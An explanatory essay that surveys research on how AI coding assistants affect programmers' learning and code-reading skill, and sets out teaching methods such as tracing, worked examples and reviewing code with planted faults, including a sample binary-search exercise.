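The 52 participants used Python at least once a week and had tried AI assistants, but they had never used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that ticks while other functions run, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They had known about the quiz beforehand, but the researchers had told them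 to code as fast as they could.

Anthropic, which supported the research, reports in its summary that people with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and people without it averaged 67%. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about three-quarters of those with it. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but this doesn't change the conclusion. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the result went against its commercial interest.

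The AI assistant saved about two minutes on average, which was not statistically significant. All 26 people who had it finished both tasks, while four of those without it ran out of time. The group without AI learned more about Trio despite completing slightly less of the work.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Those who worked without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Experienced programmers, like less experienced ones, can apparently miss the chance to learn something new when they use AI.

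### The result for reading code

The quiz had 14 questions on concepts, debugging and code reading. The gap between the groups was smallest for code reading and largest for debugging (finding and explaining errors). This comparison is only suggestive, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned it in advance and each kind of question made up only part of a short quiz.

Their explanation is that both groups saw plenty of code, but people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median person without AI met three errors, compared with one for those with the assistant. Some of these errors taught people how Trio works. A pause of one second looks like this:

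```
await trio.sleep(1)
```

If a programmer leaves out `await`, the pause never happens, and Python prints a warning. Someone whose assistant always added `await` may never have wondered what it was for.

The small gap in code reading is mildly encouraging, since people who delegate the writing can evidently still learn what code does. But reviewers also have to notice when code is wrong, which Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions tested more directly.

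### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people who had the assistant into six groups by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
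| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups in the first and fourth rows both let the assistant write the code, but the group that then worked to understand it scored more than twice as high and spent only four and a half minutes longer on the tasks. If that work caused the difference, people can learn a good deal from code they didn't write.

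The experiment can't prove this, because the participants chose how to use the assistant. Only two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it, and both may have known a lot already. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had used Python's standard library for the same kind of programming, and someone who understands the ideas behind that library will find Trio's code easier to read and ask better questions about it. The four people in the last row were the slowest and scored the lowest, so perhaps they asked for so many fixes because they were already lost. Anthropic also says this part of the study does not show cause and effect.

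The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But those rows contain the better-scoring half of the people sorted, and the better-scoring half of the group without AI would also have beaten that group's average. The comparison is therefore not evidence that careful use of AI doesn't reduce learning.

One comparison counts against retyping AI-written code as a way to learn more from it. Nine people pasted the assistant's code into their own files and nine typed it out by hand, but their quiz scores did not differ notably. This fits the finding from memory research that producing a word does little to help a person remember it when they have just read it.

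Because people choose whether to ask AI for help, researchers could vary how easy that help is to get. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) did this with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, and people asked the AI for help more often when it was easier to get. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. That comparison is still between people who chose to ask and people who chose not to, but Wu and colleagues also estimated each person's ability before the AI was available. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. Solving logic puzzles is very different from reading programs, but a similar experiment with generated code would be worth doing.

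### Whether working faster makes up for learning less

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts as obvious that people who hand a whole task to an AI learn less from it, but he disputes the finding on speed. About half the people with the assistant retyped at least some of its code, which few programmers would do at work, and he calculates that the rest were 25% faster than the group without AI. He also finds it odd that the researchers used GPT-4o, already an old model.

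Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, expect that people using newer coding agents would learn even less than those using a chat assistant, because agents require less from them. People using a chat assistant have to think about what to ask, and some participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment spent several minutes on a single question. The experiment didn't test an agent, but the expectation seems reasonable for people who would otherwise have delegated only part of the work.

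More importantly, Goedecke argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. He imagines a programmer who learns 75% as much per task with AI, which happens to be close to the ratio of the two quiz averages. That programmer would need to complete a third more tasks in the same time to break even. The people in the experiment were not nearly that much faster with AI, taking about 23 minutes with it and 25 without. Current agents may well save far more time on larger tasks.

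The calculation assumes that what people learn from separate tasks adds up. A programmer who skims ten changes may learn the same easy things ten times and never find out what `await` does. But someone who handles twice as many changes will see more of a system, and Goedecke expects them to gain breadth even if they lose depth. He doesn't claim to know which effect is larger, and suspects that nothing really replaces working through a codebase by hand.

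### Similar averages and very different programmers

In the Trio experiment, everyone started with nearly empty programs. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) instead had 21 students change an existing online shop with nearly 250 files. The first task was to let customers register, which meant changing at least five files. Eleven students could use ChatGPT, and ten could use only ordinary web resources. Everyone then had to add a login without outside help, so that the researchers could see what they had learned from the first task.

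The groups showed no major difference. Six of the 11 students with AI finished the first task, compared with four of the ten without it. One student with AI and two without it finished the second. On a test where students sketched how the system fitted together and answered detailed questions, the groups averaged 0.59 and 0.62 out of 1. With so few students, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

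Alakmeh and colleagues then studied each person's recordings, sketches and answers, and sorted the students into three types:

- Three were self-sufficient. They understood the system, planned their change and carried it out themselves.
- Ten understood the system and made their own plan, but relied on AI to carry it out or struggled without it.
- Eight relied on AI to understand or plan the change as well. Four of the five in this group who had AI for the first task finished it, but none of the eight finished anything without AI.

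The average comprehension scores were 0.73, 0.76 and 0.36 respectively. These large differences are partly circular, because the researchers used the sketches and answers to help decide who belonged to which type. They also classified students in the group without AI, and had to infer those students' reliance on it from complaints, habits and difficulties. Some of those students may simply have known little about web programming.

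The ten students in the middle understood the shop about as well as the self-sufficient students did, yet only three of them finished the first task and none finished the second. So people can apparently understand a program well without being able to change it fluently. But nobody asked these students to find faults, and all of them had also written some code, so the result doesn't show how they learned to read it.

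Alakmeh and colleagues tentatively warn of what they call the junior developer AI fallacy. Juniors who delegate easy tasks to AI may seem ahead of colleagues who stop to understand them, but fall behind when the work gets harder and the AI's suggestions get worse. Better AI could delay or prevent this. The researchers stress that only long-term studies could confirm the idea.

### Whole courses instead of single sessions

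Experiments lasting an hour or two may exaggerate the harm, because people have little reason to learn a library they will never use again. Students on a course have more reason to learn because they expect an exam. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 studies published up to late 2025. Fourteen measured productivity and ten measured learning by exam scores, with one study measuring both.

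| Outcome | Average effect of AI, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.58 |
| Learning, all exams | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| Learning, exams without AI | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| Learning, exams where the AI group could use AI | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

A confidence interval is the range of average effects that fits the data reasonably well. The last row mostly shows that people do better on a programming exam when they can use AI. The third row is the one relevant to learning, and its estimate is close to zero. That result is compatible with AI having no average effect, a modest benefit or a modest harm.

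This is much less discouraging than the 0.738 in the Trio experiment. Students on a course have teachers, repeated practice and a reason to understand the material, any of which could make up for the work they delegate to AI. But the learning studies covered only 1,069 students, gave very different results, and often didn't measure how much the students used AI. Most of the tools came from OpenAI, and none of the studies is recent enough to show the effect of today's agents. The exams also tested programming in general, so the effect on reading code could differ from the average effect.

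*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, a Technical University of Munich study that did test reading, came to a similar conclusion. In the study, 275 students did a programming exercise with unrestricted ChatGPT, with an AI tutor that gave hints but no full solutions, or without AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise but did not learn more about the concepts or become better at understanding code.

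### What people remember later

Expertise has to last, so an immediate quiz is a weak test of it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and two colleagues, 2026) tested students again after two days. It analysed results from 55 students early in their degrees, who had half an hour for three short programming tasks in C. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, and those with web search scored 69%.

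Everyone then answered ten questions without seeing their code, some about general concepts and others about details of their solutions. The students with ChatGPT scored 41% and the others 53%. After 48 hours, the scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT group had learned less in the first place, rather than forgetting faster. They had also spent about 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 for the others. The questions mainly tested memory of the tasks, so a student who did badly might still be able to read an unfamiliar C program.

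An older experiment found no such loss. Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over about three weeks. Half could use Codex, OpenAI's early code generator, to write code. On a test without AI a week after the training, the Codex group did slightly better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

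After each of the 45 writing tasks, the children in this experiment had a second task in which they had to change the code by hand, which Bergh and Vassar's students did not. Someone who has to change a generated loop has a good reason to find out how it works. This may explain the better result, but the experiments also differed in length, age group and tests, and both groups of children did the second tasks.

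There is little evidence about longer periods. Only three of the learning studies in the meta-analysis lasted more than ten weeks, and their exams came at the end of the teaching, not months later. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed students for seven weeks and found that lasting learning depended on how they practised afterwards. But the AI in that study helped students attempt problems before a lesson and did not write code for them.

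Results from mathematics give more reason for concern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on word problems, which are easy to hand to a chatbot, in supervised tests but appeared to do better on them in unsupervised work. The most likely explanation is that they had let AI do their practice, although other things may have changed over the same years.

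### Whether experts lose what they already know

All of these studies concern people learning something new. They suggest that beginners who delegate most of their work may never become expert readers. Experienced reviewers who stop writing code face a different risk, which is losing the large stock of plans and the skill in judging code that they have built up over years of practice.

The argument that programmers will get worse at reading code when AI writes it rests partly on their losing practice in thinking of solutions and finding their own mistakes. Alakmeh and colleagues also cite automation research, which found that people who only supervise a system can become less able to step in when it fails. A reviewer may have to step in when an agent can't fix its own fault.

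However, reviewers who no longer write code still read it. If use specificity holds, reading is the practice they need most, and they may now get more of it than before. But the practice helps only if they read closely and find out when they were wrong. A programmer whose own code fails usually learns about it within minutes, whereas a reviewer may not hear about a missed fault for months, if at all.

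Programmers' own accounts give some support to the more worrying view. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 others build an application with their own AI tools. All but one of those surveyed said they had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. Those who said they read carefully reported accepting fewer bugs.

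Seniority did not predict how well developers understood the code. They understood it when they had written it themselves or when it followed their team's conventions. Experience alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a person understands what an agent produces. But this finding is about understanding particular programs, and a senior developer who didn't read the code closely may still have had the skill to understand it.

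The most direct measurement of experts losing a skill comes from medicine. According to *The enrichment paradox* (2026), 19 experienced endoscopists worked for 12 weeks with AI that helped them find growths in the bowel, and their detection rate was then 21% lower than before. Like code reviewers, these doctors look for problems that are easy to miss, and three months is a short time for experts to lose so much skill. But the AI helped them with the search itself, so the closest equivalent in programming is a reviewer who relies on an AI reviewer to find faults, rather than one who closely reads code an agent wrote.

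Skills also fade at very different speeds. *The enrichment paradox* cites research in which practised physical skills, such as flying an aircraft, faded slowly, while knowledge recently learned for an exam faded fast. People build up expert code reading over many years, so it may well last longer than a student's memory of a course, even though it is not a physical skill. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how quickly programmers lose this skill.

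*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, no study had tracked people's attention or writing ability across several years of AI use. There seems to be no such study of programmers' ability to review code either. Maier and colleagues list the possible deskilling of experienced developers among the questions that still need long-term research.

Asking people about their abilities over time is not enough to show whether their expertise is growing. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves about solving problems with AI and describes its findings as an erosion of skills. But the figures behind that description include how often people used AI and how confident they felt. People can lose confidence without losing skill, and experts who are getting worse may not notice.

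A useful study would test experienced reviewers each year on unfamiliar code with known faults. It would also record how much code each person still writes, how much they read and how closely they read it. Because the reviewers would choose their own working habits, the results would need careful interpretation. The study would also need a comparison group of people who still write most of their code. Alakmeh and colleagues expect such people to become harder to find, so recruiting them would probably be easier now than in five years.

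## How code reading can be trained

If people no longer learn to read code by writing it, someone will have to teach them. Many programming courses have done little of this. King's College London's *Guideline 3* (2024), part of a series on teaching programming, criticises them for concentrating on writing on the assumption that students will pick up reading along the way.

### What reading practice needs

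Reading a lot of code is probably not enough to become good at reading it. Van Merriënboer and Paas (1990), in *Automation and Schema Acquisition in Learning Elementary Computer Programming*, describe two kinds of learning. In one, people learn to carry out familiar steps without thinking, which takes long and varied practice. In the other, they work out a general pattern, such as a programming plan, from particular programs. This can happen quickly, but only if the learner deliberately tries to generalise. Carefully comparing two loops that find a maximum may therefore teach more than skimming ten.

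To make that effort likely, an exercise should require the reader to produce something, such as a prediction, an explanation or a verdict. It should be hard enough to need thought, but not so hard that the reader can only guess. Afterwards, the reader has to find out what they missed. Van Merriënboer and Paas note that failed solutions help people learn where a pattern stops working. Someone who has used the maximum plan only on prices may always start the maximum at zero, until they see the code return 0 for freezer temperatures that are all below zero.

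Ordinary code review meets these conditions unevenly. Reviewers have to give a verdict, but they can approve a change they have barely read. The difficulty depends on what colleagues and agents submit that day. Feedback is the weakest part. If a reviewer objects to correct code, the author will usually explain why it is correct, but the reviewer may never hear about the faults they missed, even over hundreds of reviews.

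Teams could improve reviewers' code reading with little effort by telling them about each bug that later turns up in a change they approved. Teams could also keep the original change as an exercise for other people, with the eventual fix as the answer.

An AI reviewer can supply faster feedback. *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (Oliveira, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one used by master's students in Melbourne who were building software for real clients. The AI commented on their changes using a checklist but didn't supply corrected code. In both years of the study, students edited about a third of the changes again after the AI had reviewed them. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether anyone became better at reviewing. To practice reviewing, students would also need to write down their own verdict before seeing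 the AI's.

AI feedback can be wrong too. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of AI tools for understanding code and concluded that the tools' explanations were often inaccurate or unclear. Those studies date from 2022 to 2024, so the problem is probably smaller with current models.

### Teaching reading before writing

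Xie and colleagues (2019), in *A Theory of Instruction for Introductory Programming Skills*, propose teaching four skills in order for each new feature of a programming language. Learners first trace code that uses the feature, then write correct code from an exact description, such as "set profit to 87". Next they learn to recognise a template, which is much the same as a programming plan, and finally they use it to solve a problem.

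In the tracing exercises, learners cross out lines that won't run and work out what the code will print. The exercises on recognising templates are closer to code review, because learners decide whether a piece of code implements a template correctly and, if it doesn't, which part is wrong. They also record the variables' values in a table as they go, so a teacher can see whether a wrong answer came from a mistake in tracing or from not knowing the template.

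Xie and colleagues tried this with nine undergraduates who had almost no programming experience. All nine had three hours with the same explanations, but five practised all four skills and four practised only writing. The students who also practised reading completed more of the writing exercises that both groups had. They also tended to score higher on a test of all four skills, especially on recognising and using templates.

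The differences in test scores were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with nine people. The test also included kinds of reading question that only one group had practised. The writing results are more persuasive, because the other group had practised writing for longer and started with slightly more experience. They also fit Kumar's finding that students used syntax better after practising tracing. But this evidence is about beginners on their first day, and the theory deliberately leaves out debugging.

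### Explanations, worked examples and incomplete programs

Someone can trace code correctly without knowing what it is for. Teachers ask students to explain code in plain English so that they practise working out its purpose. For the shop's `order_total`, "it adds each price to a total" describes a step, while "it works out what the customer owes" gives the purpose. Fowler and colleagues describe a study by Laurie Murphy and others in which students who explained code well also tended to write better code later in the course. Explaining code is therefore a useful test, but the correlation doesn't show that practising it makes people better readers.

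Learners can also study worked examples, which are complete solutions to a problem. Van Merriënboer and Paas recommend them partly because an example can show knowledge that experts struggle to put into words. A post on the website of Communications of the ACM reports that Peter Pirolli and Mimi Recker tried worked examples in programming and found them fairly effective.

A more direct comparison comes from a programming textbook by Marcia Linn and Michael Clancy. Xie and colleagues report that learners who read expert solutions with commentary outperformed learners who wrote their own. This supports the view that guided reading can be enough, at least for beginners. The commentary may have mattered a great deal because it can explain why the expert chose one solution over another. Code from an agent often lacks that explanation.

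Van Merriënboer is also known for program completion, in which learners fill in the missing parts of a program. This combines a lot of reading with a little writing. A teacher could remove the loop condition from the shop's binary search:

```
    while ________:
```

To fill this in, the learner has to look at where `high` starts and how it moves, details that readers who rely on beacons tend to skip. A vague memory of how binary search works isn't enough.

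### Training in technical reading

Training that involves very little code may improve code reading. In *To Read or to Rotate?*, Endres, Fansher and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned beginners at the University of Michigan to one of two extra courses, each with nine weekly two-hour sessions. One taught students to read technical prose, mostly computer science research papers. They learned to use a paper's structure and figures to find its main points, and wrote summaries. The other taught spatial skills, such as imagining how an object looks after rotation, which earlier studies had found to help with programming.

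The analysis covered 57 students who attended at least six sessions and took the final tests. On a multiple-choice programming test, the reading group did significantly better overall and on questions that required tracing. The groups did not differ significantly on definitions or on choosing code to complete a program. Students didn't have to write code or review a change on the test.

The advantage was small, and no group went without training, so the experiment can't show how much either course helped. The reading group did no better than the spatial group on a general reading test, so it is unclear what the course taught them. The reading group also started with better spatial skills, which were associated with higher programming scores across the whole sample. The main analysis adjusted for students' earlier programming scores but not for this difference. Reviewers need to read specifications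 carefully, but the experiment is weak evidence that a reading course like this one would help them find faults.

### Making people work before they get the code

People who use AI can get finished code without doing any exercises. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, therefore built exercises into the AI tool. They designed seven, and students had to finish one before they could use the code. In one exercise, students had to say what the next step should be before the AI revealed the next line of its hidden solution. In another, they stepped through the finished code and predicted the values of its variables.

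The first experiment divided 82 students from a data structures course into groups of 10 or 11, and each group got a different exercise or none. The students completed four tasks with AI, then wrote two similar programs without it. In the second experiment, 42 students each used the AI with revised versions of the two exercises described above and also with no exercise, then filled in missing lines in six programs.

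| What students did with the AI's code | Average score, first experiment | Average score, second experiment | Average time, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the code and an explanation | 31.5% | 57.6% | 8 min |
| Worked out each step before seeing it | 58.3% | 55.0% | 14 min |
| Traced the code and predicted values | 54.1% | 64.3% | 21 min |

None of the differences in scores were statistically significant. With about ten people per group, even the large gaps in the first experiment could easily be due to chance. People who worked out each step had the highest average score in the first experiment and the lowest in the second.

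The researchers put more weight on how well students judged their own ability. The correlation between students' confidence and their later scores was 0.26 when they had worked out each step, 0.16 when they had just seen the code, and 0.15 when they had traced it. Reviewers would benefit from knowing when they haven't understood something. But 0.26 is a weak correlation, and the researchers don't report testing whether it was reliably higher than the other two.

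Both experiments measured code writing. If use specificity holds, practice in tracing should mainly improve reading, so the experiments may have missed some of its benefit.

Another of the exercises showed students the code but asked them three to five questions before they could use it. Several said this made them think harder, though one complained of learning only "little bits" and not how the code worked as a whole. A wider range of questions might help. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of how people understand code with AI help, used questions about maintenance, summary, mental execution and structure. For the shop's delivery charge, a tool could ask:

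- which lines to move if the discount should cover only the goods
- what the change is for
- what a customer pays for 40 euros' worth of goods with a 10% discount
- whether the function adds the charge once per order or once per item.

In that study, people could still see the code during the quiz but had only two to three minutes to answer, which discouraged them from leaving the reading until then. AI can also write simple questions about a person's own program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, at least 98% of the automatically generated questions about names and code extracts passed accuracy checks.

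Guiding students with questions doesn't always work better than helping them directly. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), students used AI teaching assistants that took one of these two approaches. Of 128 answers about a bug in which a program tried to access a position outside a list, 57% identified the bug and explained a correct fix, and the proportion was higher among students who had direct help. The researchers present this difference only as a description of their data, and explaining one bug after getting help doesn't show that a student could find the next one alone.

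### Reviewing code with planted faults

Current AI models usually solve beginners' exercises correctly, so students have little reason to check the code. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave them a reason by planting faults. Students in a first programming course at the University of Auckland described a task to an AI, which wrote the code. If the code passed its tests, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small fault, such as a loop that ran one step too far. Asking again normally produced another faulty version, so most students had to repair the code themselves. Their instructions warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes.

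The study covered 917 students. When the first code they received contained a planted fault, 68% began by editing it, compared with 45% when the AI's own attempt had failed. Students who edited the code fixed 92% of the planted faults without asking the AI again, but only 63% of the AI's own failures. This difference is unsurprising, because the code with planted faults was otherwise correct. The median repair changed four characters.

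Many students said that repairing the planted faults gave them useful practice in understanding and debugging code, and one compared it to chess puzzles. However, it isn't known whether the practice improved their skills, because there was no comparison group without planted faults and the researchers didn't test anyone before and after. Students could also see which test had failed, so they weren't practising what a reviewer has to do first, which is notice that something is wrong.

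To train reviewers, a teacher could hide the test results until they have given a verdict, and include some correct programs so that they can't assume there is a fault. Because the teacher knows where the faults are, reviewers can learn which ones they missed, feedback that ordinary review almost never provides.

Putting too many errors in a program can be counterproductive. In one exercise by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, each program contained three or four errors. Students rated their frustration at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 47 for those who just saw the code, and six of the 11 said the errors confused them. Research cited in the same paper found that incorrect examples can help advanced learners but may overwhelm beginners unless someone points out the errors.

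### A 30-minute exercise

Several of these methods can be combined in half an hour with the shop's faulty binary search, if the learner hasn't seen it before. The learner first receives only a description: given a list of order numbers in ascending order, return the position of the wanted number, or −1 if it isn't there. After making their predictions, they receive the code:

```
def binary_search(numbers, wanted):
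    low = 0
    high = len(numbers) - 1
    while low < high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if numbers[mid] == wanted:
            return mid
        if numbers[mid] < wanted:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid - 1
    return -1
```

| Step | Minutes | What the learner does | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | 4 | Writes down the right results for an empty list, a list of one number, and a longer list | Choosing inputs that might go wrong |
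| Read | 4 | Decides whether to accept the code and notes how confident they are | Giving a verdict, as in a normal review |
| Trace | 8 | Follows the code by hand for each input | Knowing exactly what each statement does |
| Explain | 4 | Says why a result is wrong and what that means for a customer | Connecting the code with its purpose |
| Repair | 4 | Makes the smallest possible correction and traces the code again | Checking that the explanation was right |
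| Compare | 6 | Studies a different correct version and looks back at the first verdict | Comparing designs and noticing what they missed |

The learner should predict that `binary_search([7], 7)` returns 0, because 7 is at position 0, but the trace gives −1. The written first verdict matters here because, without it, a learner who had accepted the code could easily believe afterwards that the loop had looked suspicious all along.

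For the last step, the teacher provides another correct version, which differs from the repaired one in three places:

| | Repaired version | Alternative version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value of `high` | `len(numbers) - 1` | `len(numbers)` |
| Loop condition | `low <= high` | `low < high` |
| When the middle number is too large | `high = mid - 1` | `high = mid` |

`high` is the last position still to be searched in the repaired version, and the position just after that in the alternative. The faulty function uses the repaired version's limits with the alternative's loop condition. A learner who sees this understands what caused the fault as well as how to correct it.

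A week or two later, the teacher could present the alternative version as new code to review. To see that it is correct, students must work out what `high` means, so those who have only learned that `low < high` is wrong will reject it. The exercise as a whole is untested, and one function can't teach much, so it would need to be part of a varied series, some with faults and some without.

### Writing some code by hand

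Some programmers may prefer to keep writing part of their code themselves. This could preserve their practice in choosing designs and dealing with the consequences, which reading exercises provide only in part. Writing code also gives them quick feedback on their mistakes and keeps them familiar with the parts they write.

Some evidence supports the last of these benefits. *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a university course in which teams of students built software. Students who wrote their code without AI understood it well throughout, while the heaviest users of AI understood very little of theirs in the middle weeks. But this is only a correlation, and some teams later improved their understanding while still using AI heavily. The report also covers only students' understanding of their own programs, so it can't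 show whether writing by hand preserved their ability to read unfamiliar code.

The main drawback of asking staff to write code by hand is lost time, and a firm that does this will probably lose more of it as agents improve.

None of these studies compared different amounts of handwritten code, so they don't show how much is enough. Nearly all of the reviewers in Baum's experiment programmed at least weekly, but they might have done just as well with less. A firm could find out by randomly assigning reviewers to code one task a month by hand, one a week or none, then testing a year later how well they all find faults planted in unfamiliar code.

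Until someone does this, it makes sense to write the code that involves real decisions and leave the routine parts to an agent. Typing out an agent's solution is a poor substitute for writing one. In the first experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students who had to type over the AI's code took 17 minutes on average, compared with ten for students who were only shown it, and some called the typing tedious or repetitive. A quicker option is to spend five minutes sketching a solution before asking the agent for one, then compare the two.
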